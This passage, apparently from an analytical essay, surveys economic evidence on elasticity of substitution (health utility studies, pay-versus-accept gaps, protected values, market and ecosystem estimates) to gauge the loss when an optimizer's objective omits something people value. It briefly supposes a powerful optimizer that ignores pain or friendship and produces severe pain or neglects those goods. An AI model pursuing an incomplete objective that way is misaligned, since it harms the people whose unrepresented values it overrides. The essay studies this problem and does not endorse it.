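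Attema, l'Haridon and van de Kuilen (2019), in *Measuring Multivariate Risk Preferences in the Health Domain*, tested 98 people at a Dutch university who earned course credits. The participants imagined having €240,000 and 40 years to live. When they stood to gain, for example, €20,000 or nine extra years, about 77% of choices were for getting exactly one of the two. When they stood to lose, for example, €30,000 or one year, 68% of choices were for the gamble of losing both or neither. Money and years thus looked like substitutes when people faced gains and complements when they faced losses.

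A single utility function could produce this result only if the relation between money and life changed near €240,000 and 40 years, the starting point the experimenters happened to choose. It seems more likely that people treat gains and losses differently.

Torrance and colleagues met the same problem in 1982. Jeffrey Krischer had earlier studied the treatment of children born with a cleft lip and palate, and found that most people treated speech and appearance as substitutes. Krischer's outcomes were improvements on the child's condition at birth, whereas the Hamilton parents were healthy and saw every state as a loss. The HUI3 and EQ-5D also describe departures from full health, so the interviews used to value them may exaggerate how far health dimensions are complements.

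The framing also matters when an objective omits something people value. People who have friends now would see a future with great wealth and no friendship as a loss of friendship, but people who compare it with other possible futures might see it only as a gain in wealth.

The clearest evidence for complements concerns quality and length of life. In *Multivariate risk preferences in the QALY model*, Attema, Frasch and L'Haridon (2020) gave 121 business students choices between gambles, starting from 40 years of life at 60% of full health. In one choice, the first gamble gave an even chance of 40 years at 40% or 30 years at 60%, and the second gave an even chance of 30 years at 40% or 40 years at 60%. Across such questions, about 90% of choices were for the gamble that, like the second one here, puts the bad outcomes together.

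Simple multiplication predicts this result. If the value of a life is its quality times its length, the first gamble is worth 17 healthy years on average and the second 18. But quality and length are an unusual pair, because nobody can enjoy good health after death. The result is therefore weak evidence about pairs such as friendship and novelty, which don't depend on each other in this way.

### From health to everything else people value

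Only some dimensions of a health questionnaire have a total absence as their worst level. The HUI3's worst level for hearing is ["Unable to hear at all"]. Pain is different because the harm comes from the presence of something bad. *Valuing Health for Regulatory Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* (Institute of Medicine, 2006) reports that the second version of the index describes the worst pain as severe, constantly disruptive and not relieved by drugs. An optimizer that ignored pain might produce pain worse than that.

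Most respondents have never been in the health states they rate. They may think mainly of the shock of going blind, while people who have been blind for years have partly adapted. They may also include effects on work, income and relationships, even though the interviewer asks them to hold other things constant. A value of 0.42 for blindness would then reflect those losses as well as the loss of sight.

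Health questions also leave out the possibility of having far more of everything else, which matters greatly for a powerful optimizer. The other dimensions in a corner state are already at their best, so nobody can offer a deaf person ten times normal eyesight as compensation. In the earlier example, where σ is 2 and κ is 0.5, losing one of two attributes leaves half the value if the other stays at 1, but all of it if the other can rise to 4. A corner value of 0.5 is therefore compatible with full compensation, as in that example, but also with a value that stays at 0.5 however much of the other attribute there is.

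The Health Utilities Index covers dimensions chosen largely because members of the public considered them important, and people need some health to enjoy almost anything else. The losses in these studies are therefore probably larger than the loss from omitting a typical attribute, such as one kind of music or scenery.

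## What people would pay or accept for losing a whole good

Unlike health questionnaires, questions about money can include compensation for a loss. Economists measure *willingness to pay*, the most someone would give up to keep a good, and *willingness to accept*, the least they would take to lose it. Income limits how much people can pay, but the compensation they require has no upper limit.

The omission problem is closer to the question about compensation, because the good is gone and people may have more of everything else.

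### Two prices for the same loss

Suppose someone has an income m of 100 and 25 units of a public good q, such as parkland. If their utility is √m + √q, it starts at 10 + 5 = 15 and would fall to 10 without the park. Paying 75 to keep the park would leave them an income of 25 and a utility of 5 + 5 = 10, the same as without the park, so 75 is the most they would pay. If they lost the park and received 125, their income would rise to 225 and their utility would return to 15, so 125 is the least they would accept.

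With Cobb-Douglas utility, √(m · q), losing the park reduces utility to zero at any income. The person would pay up to their full income of 100 to keep it, and no finite sum would compensate them for losing it. The table shows both amounts for CES utility with equal weights.

| σ | Most they would pay | Least they would accept |
|---|---|---|
| infinite | 25 | 25 |
| 11 | 31 | 32 |
| 2 | 75 | 125 |
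| 1.5 | 95 | 333 |
| 1.1 | just under 100 | 105,000 |
| 1 or less | 100 | no finite sum |

The income left after the payment gives the retained share, which is a quarter when σ is 2. But the payment is almost the same when σ is 1.1 as when it is 1, the point at which the good becomes essential, so only the compensation shows the difference.

### Why substitutes narrow the gap

Economists used to expect what people would pay for a good to be close to what they would accept for losing it, because most goods account for a small part of people's income. *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Hanemann, 1991) showed that the gap also depends on how well other goods can replace it, and can be anything from zero to infinity. The gap grows with the good's income elasticity (the percentage by which demand rises when income rises by 1%) divided by its elasticity of substitution with other goods.

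Compensation gives people more money but no more of the good. If the good is hard to replace, extra money becomes less useful compared with it, so each further bit of the loss takes more money to offset. If the good has a perfect substitute, the most people would pay to keep it equals the least they would accept for losing it.

The gap between what people would pay and what they would accept also depends on the size of the loss. With utility √m + √q, a person would pay 2.01 to keep one of the park's 25 units, or accept 2.03 to lose it. The gap is 1% for that unit and 67% for the whole park.

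To check whether a gap is too large for this explanation, we can calculate how much the payment would have to rise with income. People who lose a good and receive the compensation they asked for would pay that same sum to get it back. In the example, someone with 225 and no park would pay 125 for it, while someone with 100 and no park would pay 75. An extra 125 of income therefore adds 50 to the payment, or 0.40 for each extra unit of income. In general, this figure is 1 minus the ratio of the payment to the compensation.

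### Candy bars, lunches and mugs

*Resolving Differences in Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Shogren, Shin and colleagues, 1994) tested Hanemann's result in auctions with 142 students at Iowa State University. Buyers received a small piece of candy and bid to exchange it for a full-size candy bar. Sellers started with the bar and stated how much money they would need to exchange it for the small piece. The winning buyer paid the second-highest bid, a rule that gives people no reason to misstate what the good is worth to them. A computer picked one round to count for real money.

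In the first of five rounds, buyers offered 40 cents on average and sellers asked for 51. By the last round, buyers offered 39 cents and sellers asked for 37, close to the difference between the two candies' shop prices.

Shogren and colleagues auctioned a good without close substitutes, a safer lunch. Buyers had $15 and an ordinary lunch with the usual small risk of food poisoning, and could bid for a lunch with a risk of one in 100 million. Sellers started with the safer lunch. Everyone had to eat their lunch before taking the money home. After ten rounds, the experimenters explained how likely and how serious the illness was, then ran ten more.

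Each session dealt with one germ. The table shows average bids from the last four rounds, excluding the highest and lowest bidders, and the results of the check described above.

| Germ | Buyers | Sellers | Implied spending from each extra dollar of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Campylobacter* | $0.88 | $2.29 | $0.62 |
| *Salmonella* | $0.56 | $1.23 | $0.54 |
| *Staphylococcus aureus* | $0.91 | $3.33 | $0.73 |
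| *Trichinella spiralis* | $0.82 | $5.42 | $0.85 |
| *Clostridium perfringens* | $0.43 | $2.00 | $0.79 |

The gap lasted for the lunches and disappeared for the candy, as Hanemann's result predicts, although the difference for *Staphylococcus* could be due to chance. But the gaps are much too large for imperfect substitution alone to explain. If it were the whole explanation, students would spend more than half of an extra dollar on making a single lunch safer.

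Shogren and colleagues also examined the idea that people become attached to whatever they own. Daniel Kahneman and colleagues had found that sellers of Cornell coffee mugs asked for about twice what buyers offered, even after practice, although the campus store sold the same mugs. When Shogren's group used Iowa State mugs, sellers asked for an average of $6.55 and buyers offered $2.37 in the first round, but by the fourth round the averages were $3.06 and $2.90.

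The economist Gwendolyn Morrison objected that this design didn't properly test for attachment, which might exist but be too weak to be statistically significant. With only 15 people in each group, the mug experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Shogren and Hayes (1997) published a reply.

The result was more mixed in *Experiments on the Difference between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (1993), where having a substitute narrowed the gap but still left a significant difference. Across published studies, sellers ask on average for about 3.3 times what buyers offer, and about 6.2 times for environmental goods, which tend to have few substitutes. The gap is smaller for ordinary private goods and for people who have experience valuing the good in real markets. Horowitz and McConnell, in *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies*, note that nearly all researchers have found the ratio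 much higher than they would expect from economic intuition.

### Loss aversion, inexperience and protest

*Loss aversion* is the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* combines 607 estimates from 150 articles and finds that losses count about 1.96 times as much on average. Sellers would then ask for about twice what a good is worth to them. If buyers also feel the payment as a loss, they would offer only about half of what it is worth to them, and the ratio of asking price to offer would be about 3.8. Loss aversion could therefore produce the average ratio of 3.3 even for goods with perfect substitutes, but probably not the 6.2 for environmental goods.

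*Loss of Substitutability* finds that when nothing can replace a loss, people demand infinite compensation in the standard model but a finite sum under loss aversion. A large but finite demand is weak evidence that a good is hard to replace, since loss aversion could be the reason.

Inexperienced people can demand enormous sums. In the first *Salmonella* round, sellers asked for $8,029 on average. The averages with and without the highest and lowest bids imply that one student asked for about $100,000 to eat an ordinary lunch. Over the last four rounds, the average for the whole group was $1.62. A one-time survey would have recorded something close to a refusal.

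*Protest answers* come from people who object to the question, perhaps because they think nobody should be able to buy something that is already theirs by right. Researchers who discard these answers in effect assume that no good is essential. If they treat every refusal as an infinite value, a single refusal makes the average infinite. Using the median avoids both problems, but it doesn't show why some people refused.

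### A year without search engines, friends or toilets

In *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019) offered American Facebook users between $1 and $1,000 to give up the site for a month. They carried out the choice for one respondent in every 200 and checked that the person stayed off it. The median user needed about $48 in 2016. People who also used Instagram or YouTube valued Facebook less, as expected if the services are partial substitutes.

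Students in a European laboratory needed a median of €536 to give up WhatsApp for a month, compared with €97 for Facebook and nothing for Twitter. They explained that they used WhatsApp to keep in touch with family, friends and colleagues. Part of the €536 compensates for being the only one to leave. If everyone lost WhatsApp at once, they would presumably move to another service together, and each person would lose less.

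Brynjolfsson and colleagues also asked American internet users about losing every service of one kind for a year. These choices were hypothetical.

| What people would lose | Median compensation, 2017 |
|---|---|
| All search engines | $17,530 |
| All email | $8,414 |
| All digital maps | $3,648 |
| All streaming video | $1,173 |
| All social media | $322 |
| All instant messaging | $155 |

The medians are finite, so at least half of the respondents would accept some amount of money for losing a whole category. But the medians would still be finite if four in ten people refused any amount. Many respondents need search engines and email for work, so some of the compensation would replace lost earnings.

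In another experiment, people repeatedly chose the best and worst options from sets of losses, including salary cuts. The results are closer to what people would pay than to what they would accept. Respondents considered losing search engines for a year less bad than earning $1,000 less, even though the median compensation required for that loss was $17,530. If imperfect substitution explained this difference, people would have to spend at least 94 cents of each extra dollar on search engines, so the way the question was asked must explain most of it.

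People ranked going a year without toilets at home as worse than earning $20,000 less, the largest cut on the list. They ranked going a year without meeting friends in person as slightly less bad than earning $1,000 less, and only a little worse than having no television at home. For someone earning $50,000, a loss worth less than $1,000 would mean a retained share of at least 0.98.

This result suggests that in-person contact with friends is far from essential, but the loss was temporary and respondents could still phone or write to their friends. Most had presumably never gone a year without seeing a friend, but could easily imagine having no toilet.

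### Refusals to trade at any price

Some people say no sum would be enough to make up for the loss. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, describe *sacred values*, which a moral community treats as infinitely important and refuses to compare with things like money. They asked members of student political groups to judge ordinary purchases, such as food and houses, and the buying and selling of votes, human organs and adoption rights. On a scale from 1 to 7, outrage averaged 4.5 for trade in votes, organs and adoption rights, compared with 2.7 for ordinary purchases.

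Libertarians hardly objected to any of these trades, while socialists disliked even some ordinary ones. The groups may have disagreed only about what money should be able to buy, since a person can think votes or kidneys are very valuable and still want to allow their sale.

In a second experiment, 228 people read about a hospital director who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant to save a five-year-old boy or on other hospital needs. Average outrage was 1.5 if the director quickly chose to save the boy, but 3.4 if he did so only after long thought. When the choice was between the lives of two children, long thought made people less critical.

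People object to weighing a life against money even when the decision is to save the life. Tetlock and colleagues argue that someone who puts a price on a friendship is no longer acting as a friend. If so, loyalty may lead people to refuse to name a price, even if they don't believe a life without friends would be worthless.

Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, propose that values people refuse to trade are absolute rules about actions, not judgments of outcomes. Ritov and Baron (1999), in *Protected values and omission bias*, found that people with such values were especially opposed to causing harm, compared with letting it happen. A person might refuse to cut down a forest for any sum and still think a richer world with one fewer forest would be better overall. The damage from an incomplete objective depends on how good the resulting world is, which a rule about actions doesn't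 measure.

### When refusals soften

Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, tested how firmly people hold these values. In their first experiment, they asked 50 students about 13 actions, such as cutting down an old-growth forest. In 57% of cases, the students said that no benefit could justify the action. When asked to think of an exception, they found one for about half of these cases, but they changed only about a tenth of their original refusals.

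A later experiment asked people to look for exceptions to some of their refusals but not others. The share of absolute answers fell from 48% to 34% for the refusals they examined and stayed at about 46% for the rest. Some refusals were apparently generalizations that people had not thought through.

However, many of the exceptions don't show whether other goods can make up for the loss. Baron and Leshner challenged 51 refusals in this experiment. Of these, 18 led to no exception, 20 led to a trade for more of the same thing, such as losing one species to save several others, and only nine led to a trade for something different. A person who would sacrifice one species to save ten may still think that no amount of money could replace them all.

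Baron and Leshner also varied the probability of harm. Respondents considered a genetically engineered wheat that could, for example, reduce child malnutrition but might cause deaths or extinctions. Even when they had said the wheat was acceptable only if it did no harm, they approved it in 43% of cases if the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million, and in 7.5% of cases if the chance of harm was one in ten.

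This is hard to reconcile with an infinitely bad loss, unless people treat very small probabilities as zero, but a good can be essential without its loss being infinitely bad. If utility is √(m · q) and people maximize its expected value, the person with an income of 100 would accept these risks of losing the whole park:

| Chance of losing the park | Income needed to accept the risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100.2 |
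| 1 in 2 | 400 |
| Certain | no finite sum |

Baron and Leshner give the example of people who say they would never trade life for money but would cross a street to collect $1,000. They may, without contradiction, accept a tiny risk of death for a modest sum and refuse any sum for certain death, since money is no use to them once they are dead.

The evidence is mixed on how firm these refusals are. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often accept a forbidden trade when someone presents it as a routine decision or a tragic choice between two sacred values. But *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects* (Tanner and Medin, 2004) found that framing the outcomes differently changed the answers of people with few protected values but not of those with strong ones.

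In *Paying for Kidneys?*, Elías, Lacetera and Macis (2019) asked 2,666 Americans about legalizing payments to kidney donors. Many supported or opposed payments regardless of how many extra transplants would result, but about 18% would switch to supporting them if the increase was large enough. Respondents particularly disliked direct payments by patients, which they considered unfair. Someone could object to patients paying and still think that money can fully compensate a donor for the loss of a kidney.

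One way to test a refusal is to ask what the same person would pay to keep the good. Under CES utility, someone for whom the good is essential would pay their entire income. The payment can be smaller if the benefit of extra income has a ceiling. For example, if utility is additive and each 1% rise in income reduces the value of an extra dollar by 2%, someone whom no sum could compensate would pay at least half their income to keep the good. So if someone would refuse any sum to go a year without seeing friends, but would not give up $1,000 of salary to avoid such a year, they are probably objecting to the sale itself.

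## Substitution estimates from markets and the natural environment

People's purchases avoid the problem of protest answers, because a shopper who faces a higher price must either pay it or buy less. If σ is constant, the amounts x and y that people buy of two goods follow

ln(x/y) = constant − σ · ln(P/Q)

where P is the price of x and Q is the price of y. If coffee becomes 10% more expensive relative to tea, and people respond by buying about 20% less coffee relative to tea, σ is about 2. Spending shows whether σ is above or below 1. After the price rise, people spend less on coffee relative to tea if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1 they spend more, because they cut their purchases by a smaller percentage than the price went up.

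Economists have to separate this response from the effects of changes in taste and income. A fashion for coffee raises both its price and its sales, which makes σ look lower than it is. People also buy more restaurant meals and fewer potatoes as they get richer, even if prices stay the same.

### Narrow groups of products

Trade economists estimate σ for very similar things, such as the same product from different countries, because they want to know how much people gain from having more varieties. A new variety has no earlier price, so an ordinary price index can't include the gain from its arrival. Feenstra's method gets around this by using spending. Let λ be the share of spending that goes to varieties available in both years. The cost of living then changes by the price index for those varieties, multiplied by

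(λ in the second year / λ in the first year)^(1/(σ − 1))

Suppose the prices of existing beers stay the same and new beers attract 20% of spending, so λ falls from 1 to 0.8. Beer drinkers gain as much as they would from a 14% fall in the price of all beer if σ is 2.5, or an 8% fall if σ is 3.8. If beers that accounted for 10% of spending disappear at the same time, λ starts at 0.9, and the gain at σ = 2.5 drops to about 7.5%. The mathematics is the same as for the retained share, but applied to arrivals as well as losses.

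Broda and Weinstein (2006), in *Globalization and the Gains From Variety*, studied American imports from 1972 to 2001 in fine detail and found that previously unmeasured growth in variety was an important source of the country's gains from trade. Hungerland (2017), in *The Gains from Import Variety in Two Globalisations*, estimated σ for German imports product by product. The median was 3.8 before the First World War and is 2.5 today. If people lost one of ten equally valued varieties, the retained share would be 0.96 with σ at 3.8 and 0.93 with σ at 2.5, so omissions within a narrow group do little harm.

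### Food, goods and services

Estimates for broad categories are much lower. In *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2020) divided the spending of American households from 1999 to 2010 into food eaten at home, manufactured goods and services. Their utility function lets demand for each category grow at a different rate as people get richer, which separates the effect of income from that of prices. To reduce the influence of local demand, they predicted each region's prices from prices elsewhere in the country.

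Comin and colleagues' main estimate of σ is 0.26. When services become 10% more expensive relative to manufactured goods, households reduce the quantity of services they buy relative to goods by less than 3%, so their spending on services relative to goods rises by about 7%. Using data on employment and prices in 39 countries since the Second World War, they estimate σ at 0.57. The estimates vary a good deal between groups of countries, but σ is below 1 in every version.

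With σ below 1, even a partial loss can be beyond compensation. If a category accounts for a share s of spending, the largest loss that unlimited amounts of everything else could offset is

1 − s^(σ/(1 − σ))

The table applies this formula to the average spending shares of the American households.

| Category | Share of spending | Largest loss at σ = 0.26 | Largest loss at σ = 0.57 |
|---|---|---|---|
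| Food at home | 12% | 53% | 94% |
| Manufactured goods | 27% | 37% | 82% |
| Services | 61% | 16% | 48% |

The figure of 53% for food is believable, since people who lost more than half of their food might well starve. The figure of 16% for services is implausible because it implies that a family who had to give up a sixth of their housing, health care and entertainment would be worse off even with unlimited food and manufactured goods. Either σ is not constant over such large changes, or households need more time to adjust than the survey covered. For example, a family can't easily move to a smaller home within a few months of a rent increase. The data from 39 countries cover decades, which may partly explain why they give a higher σ.

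### Whether broader categories are harder to replace

These estimates fit the hypothesis that σ falls as categories broaden. This is plausible because a broad category already contains its members' closest substitutes. Tea can replace coffee, for example, but giving up all drinks removes both and leaves nothing similar.

However, two equally broad groupings can give very different results. In *Two Perspectives on Preferences and Structural Transformation*, Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi (2013) estimated preferences for food, manufactured goods and services in two ways, using American data for 1947 to 2010. They first classified each purchase by what the household finally bought, so a cotton shirt counted entirely as a manufactured good. They then classified it by *value added*, the contribution of each industry, so the shirt counted as part raw cotton, part manufacturing and part retail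 service.

The estimate of σ was 0.85 for final purchases and 0.002 for value added. The utility function also allows for subsistence levels, so these figures are not exactly elasticities of substitution. Measured by value added, Americans consumed manufacturing and services in nearly constant proportions for six decades, even though relative prices changed a great deal.

Herrendorf and colleagues use eating out to explain the gap. When they classify final purchases, food from a supermarket belongs to agriculture and a restaurant meal belongs to services. People can replace one with the other, so agriculture and services look like fairly good substitutes. When they classify by value added, the ingredients of both meals count as agriculture, and this source of substitution disappears. They argue that σ can be near zero even when there is plenty of substitution within each category, as when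 people go to a film instead of a football match.

Estimates of σ for human values would likewise depend on how one divides up the values. Dinner parties, choirs and football clubs can replace one another fairly well because they all provide company. If the attributes are activities like these, σ may be well above 1. If they are ingredients of many activities, as friendship and freedom seem to be, σ is probably lower, because replacing one activity with another doesn't make up for a missing ingredient. Omitting choirs from an objective then loses little, but omitting companionship makes all of these activities worse.

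This is only an analogy, because friendship and freedom have no market price. The best evidence on a broad good that also lacks one comes from the natural environment.

### What people would pay for nature

*Ecosystem services* are the benefits that people get from nature, such as clean water, pollination and scenery. Few of them have a price, so economists infer σ from surveys that ask what people would pay for an improvement. Under CES utility, the value of a little more nature, E, in terms of ordinary consumption, C, is proportional to

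(C/E)^(1/σ)

Neighbors share the same air and lake, so E is the same for all of them. Someone who consumes 1% more than a neighbor should therefore be willing to pay 1/σ percent more for a cleaner lake. This percentage is the *income elasticity of willingness to pay*, and σ is 1 divided by it.

*Limits to substitution between ecosystem services and manufactured goods* (Drupp, 2016) collects 18 studies that report this figure. Their values of σ range from 0.86 to 7.14, and the average response to income implies a σ of 2.31. Only two studies imply a σ below 1. The first used people's actual behavior to study air quality in Italy, while three surveys about air quality in other countries imply values from 3.1 to 5. The second used Swiss votes about landscapes. Felix Schläpfer, who co-wrote the Swiss study, has argued that the usual survey design weakens the apparent effect of income, which would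 make σ look too high.

Drupp, Turk and colleagues (2023) assembled the largest collection of evidence in *Global evidence on the income elasticity of willingness to pay*. They screened more than 2,000 articles and found 735 usable pairs of average income and average willingness to pay, from 396 studies. They estimate an income elasticity of 0.59, so σ is 1.70, with an error range of 1.38 to 2.22. The table converts some of their results for particular services into σ. Its last column gives the retained share if an objective omits an attribute that has that σ and should receive a tenth of all resources.

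| Ecosystem service | Income elasticity | σ | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water purification and waste treatment | 0.43 | 2.3 | 0.92 |
| Air quality | 0.52 | 1.9 | 0.89 |
| All services | 0.59 | 1.7 | 0.86 |
| Recreation and ecotourism | 0.74 | 1.4 | 0.74 |
| Biodiversity | 0.77 | 1.3 | 0.70 |
| Spiritual and religious values | 0.87 | 1.1 | 0.49 |

Taken at face value, these figures mean that nature is hard to replace but not essential. They also suggest that people can replace nature's practical services more easily than the parts of nature they value for their own sake. But the differences between services are uncertain, and the margin of error for spiritual values includes a σ below 1. The overall estimate also depends on the statistical model. With very few control variables, the income elasticity falls from 0.59 to 0.38, which would put σ at about 2.6.

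A more basic weakness is that the method compares people with different incomes and the same environment. It measures how the value of money changes as people get richer, and CES utility then fixes how the value of nature changes as nature gets scarcer. Other functions don't link the two. Suppose utility is

C^0.41/0.41 + ln E

People with this utility function would have an income elasticity of exactly 0.59, as in the surveys. Yet their utility falls without limit as E approaches zero, so nature is essential to them. This would hardly show up in the surveys, because most of them cover modest improvements. The average respondent has an income of about $38,000 and would pay $164 a year.

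### How fast scarcity raises the value of nature

Economies usually grow while nature stagnates or shrinks. Under CES utility, the value of an ecosystem service relative to ordinary goods rises each year by about

(1/σ) × (growth of consumption − growth of ecosystem services)

If consumption grows by 2% a year and ecosystem services shrink by 0.5%, the ratio of consumption to ecosystem services grows by about 2.5% a year, which makes it about 12 times as large after a century. The last column below assumes that ecosystem services start at a tenth of the combined value of consumption and ecosystem services.

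| σ | Yearly rise in relative value | Value of one unit after 100 years | Nature's share of total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | about 140 times as high | 57% |
| 1 | 2.5% | 12 times | 10% |
| 1.7 | 1.5% | 4.3 times | 4% |
| 2 | 1.25% | 3.5 times | 3% |

When σ is below 1, the value of each unit of nature rises faster than its relative quantity falls, so nature's share of total value grows as nature becomes scarcer. When σ is above 1, that share shrinks, even though each remaining unit is worth more.

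The average σ can therefore mislead when some services are much harder to replace than others. Suppose two services are equally valuable today, one with a σ of 0.5 and the other with a σ of 3. After the century in this example, the first makes up 98% of their combined value. Drupp quotes the economists Thomas Sterner and Martin Persson making this point about clean water and pollination, which people take for granted while they are plentiful. An average σ should mislead in the same way when an objective omits many attributes.

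A subsistence level has a similar effect. Drupp assumes that people need 15% of today's ecosystem services to survive, and uses past growth rates of 1.88% a year for consumption and −0.52% for ecosystem services. With the average survey result, σ starts at 2, drops to 1.56 after 150 years and falls below 1 after 255. It falls below 1 after 201 years if people need 20% of today's services, and after 333 years if they need 10%.

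Governments have begun to use such figures. Dutch guidance assumes that the relative value of ecosystem services rises by 1% a year. Drupp and colleagues estimate a rise of about 1.7% a year for ecosystem services as a whole and 1.3% for forests. The World Bank holds the value of each hectare constant when it estimates the value of forests. Allowing for the rise would increase the total by about 40% over a 100-year horizon.

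### Climate damages that money can't offset

Climate economists compare the cost of cutting emissions now with damage that occurs decades or centuries later. They *discount* that damage, giving it less weight the later it happens. In a 2007 paper, Michael Hoel and Thomas Sterner showed that the rising relative value of nature works against discounting. At a discount rate of 4%, a loss of one dollar a century from now counts for 2 cents today. If the loss is an amount of nature worth one dollar at today's values, and nature becomes scarcer as in the table, it counts for 7 cents at σ = 2 and about $2.80 at σ = 0.5. The second figure is higher than the one dollar the same loss would count for if it happened today.

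Sterner and Persson applied this idea to DICE, William Nordhaus's widely used model of the economy and the climate. Standard DICE has a single consumption good, so people can make up for any climate damage by consuming more. Sterner and Persson added an environmental good, which warming reduces and ordinary consumption replaces poorly. The changed model supported deep emission cuts without the very low discount rate that the British government's *Stern Review* had relied on. According to Drupp and colleagues, Drupp and Hänsel more recently found that limited substitution raises the *social cost of carbon*, the harm from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide, by more than 50% compared with perfect substitutes.

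Martin Weitzman raised the same issue by asking whether damage multiplies consumption or adds to it. Let D be the harm from a certain amount of warming. One possible utility function is −(1 + D)/C, in which warming in effect removes a fixed percentage of consumption. Another is −(1/C + D), in which the harm is a separate term that doesn't depend on how rich people are. If D is 0.02, both functions imply that warming today would be as bad as losing 2% of consumption. They diverge as people become richer:

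| Consumption compared with today | Loss if damage is multiplicative | Loss if damage is additive |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 2% | 2% |
| 10 times as much | 2% | 17% |
| 100 times as much | 2% | 67% |

If we count a stable climate as a good, the multiplicative function has a σ of 1 and the additive function has a σ of 0.5. Under the additive function, people who are a hundred times richer would give up two thirds of their consumption to undo the warming, because further consumption adds almost nothing to their utility.

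The additive form is worse here only because −1/C has an upper limit. If the first term is √C instead, and the harm again equals 2% of consumption today, the harm falls to 0.2% of consumption when consumption is a hundred times higher. So knowing that damage is additive is not enough to tell how serious it will be.

The strongest conclusions in this literature depend on a σ below 1. Drupp points out that nearly all the modeling studies assumed such a value without evidence to support it, and that nearly all the surveys imply a value above 1. At σ = 1.7, the correction for scarcity is still worth making, but it doesn't outweigh ordinary discounting at 4%. Anyone who prefers 0.5 has to argue that the surveys miss the services that matter most, or that σ will fall as nature declines. Both arguments are plausible but have little direct evidence behind them.

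### Whether technology widens substitution

One argument against worrying about low values of σ is that people get better at replacing things. Filtration plants can replace some of what wetlands do, air conditioning makes heat less harmful, and farmers can breed crops for a drier climate. As a natural service becomes scarcer, a replacement becomes more profitable, so more people try to invent one. If σ is 0.5 now but new technology raises it to 2 within a century, a unit of nature in the earlier example would be worth 3.5 times as much as today, instead of 140 times as much if σ stayed at 0.5. Economists call the view that produced capital can largely replace nature *weak sustainability*, and the opposing view *strong sustainability*.

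The argument is persuasive for services that people want only for their results. Hardly anyone minds whether a marsh or a machine cleaned the water, which is consistent with the relatively high σ for water purification. But soil formation, the water cycle and a stable climate may be very hard to replace fully, according to work cited by Drupp. People may also reject a replacement that works. For example, even a perfect film of a forest doesn't satisfy someone who wants the forest to exist.

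These market data also show little sign that substitution gets easier with time. Hungerland's median estimate for German imports fell over a century of rapid technical progress. Comin and colleagues estimate a σ of 0.33 for American households before 2005 and 0.25 afterwards, a difference well within the margin of error. But these figures measure how readily people switch between existing products, and a new technology often works by adding new ones.

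Scarcity leads to new substitutes only if someone gains by providing them. When wild fish become scarce, their price rises and fish farming becomes profitable. An attribute that a proxy omits has no such price, because the optimizer's score doesn't depend on how scarce the attribute is. An optimizer that ignored friendship would therefore look for a substitute only if the substitute happened to raise its score.

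## Why choices near the status quo do not reveal value at zero

When people have some of every good, their choices show how much they value a little more or less of one good at present levels, which gives the slope of utility at that point. Many utility functions have the same slope there but assign very different utilities to having none of the good. Economists call this an *identification problem*, because several answers fit the data equally well and more data of the same kind doesn't help.

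### A small cut and a complete loss

Suppose ten goods matter equally and a person has one unit of each. The amount of one good then falls while the other nine stay the same. The table shows the percentage loss of CES utility, which equals the percentage cut in all ten goods that would be equally bad.

| Cut in one good | Plain sum | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00% | 1.02% | 1.05% | 1.10% |
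| 50% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 6.7% | 9.1% |
| 90% | 9% | 13% | 21% | 47% |
| 99% | 9.9% | 17% | 37% | 91% |
| 100% | 10% | 19% | 100% | 100% |

(At σ = 2, a complete loss costs 19% here and not the 10% of the retained-share formula, because nobody moves the freed resources to the other nine goods.)

For a small cut c, written as a fraction, the loss is approximately

0.1c + 0.045c²/σ

The elasticity appears only in the second term, which is very small when c is small. For a household with $50,000 a year, the 10% cut would be as bad as losing $500 under the plain sum, $512 at σ = 2, $524 at σ = 1 and $549 at σ = 0.5. No survey question about money is precise enough to distinguish $512 from $524. Yet if the good disappeared, the loss would be as bad as losing a fifth of the household's income at σ = 2 and all of it at σ = 1.

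### Measuring the elasticity where people live

Market data can be more informative than this, because we can use them to estimate σ itself. But that estimate applies to present amounts, and we can use it to infer value at zero only if σ stays constant as the amount falls to zero.

Two hypothetical households have the ten goods above. The first has a σ of 2 everywhere. The second needs a tenth of its present amount of one good to survive, and has CES utility in what it has beyond that, with an elasticity of 2.2. At present amounts, the subsistence level lowers the second household's σ between this good and the rest to exactly 2, so both households respond to small price changes in the same way.

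| Cut in the vital good | Loss if σ is always 2 | Loss with a subsistence level |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.02% | 1.02% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 90% | 13% | 16% |
| 100% | 19% | death |

Even an experiment that halved the amount of the good would hardly tell the two households apart. A doctor could easily tell them apart by finding out how much of the good a body needs.

### Water and diamonds

Adam Smith pointed out in 1776 that water is extremely useful but very cheap, while diamonds have little use but are very expensive. Later economists explained that a price reflects the value of one more unit. Water is plentiful, so another liter is worth little, even though people would suffer greatly without any.

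Suppose someone uses 100 liters of water a day at 0.2 cents a liter, and cuts back by about 0.5% when the price rises by 1%. A straight demand curve fits these facts, and it would make the first liter worth 0.6 cents and all 100 liters worth 40 cents a day. The facts are equally consistent with a curve on which the value of another liter is proportional to 1/q², where q is the number of liters used a day. On that curve, the water beyond the first three liters is worth $6.47 a day and the water beyond the first liter is worth $19.80. The total grows without limit as the starting quantity approaches zero.

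We know the straight line is wrong for water because people die of thirst, a fact we didn't learn from water bills. Friendship and novelty have no equally clear biological minimum, so it is much harder to tell which of the two kinds of curve fits them.

The philosopher Mark Sagoff argues that markets already give nature's services an efficient price, even when that price is zero. He may be right about one more breath of air, but a price of zero for the next unit is compatible with any value for the whole supply.

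### A price for the world's ecosystems

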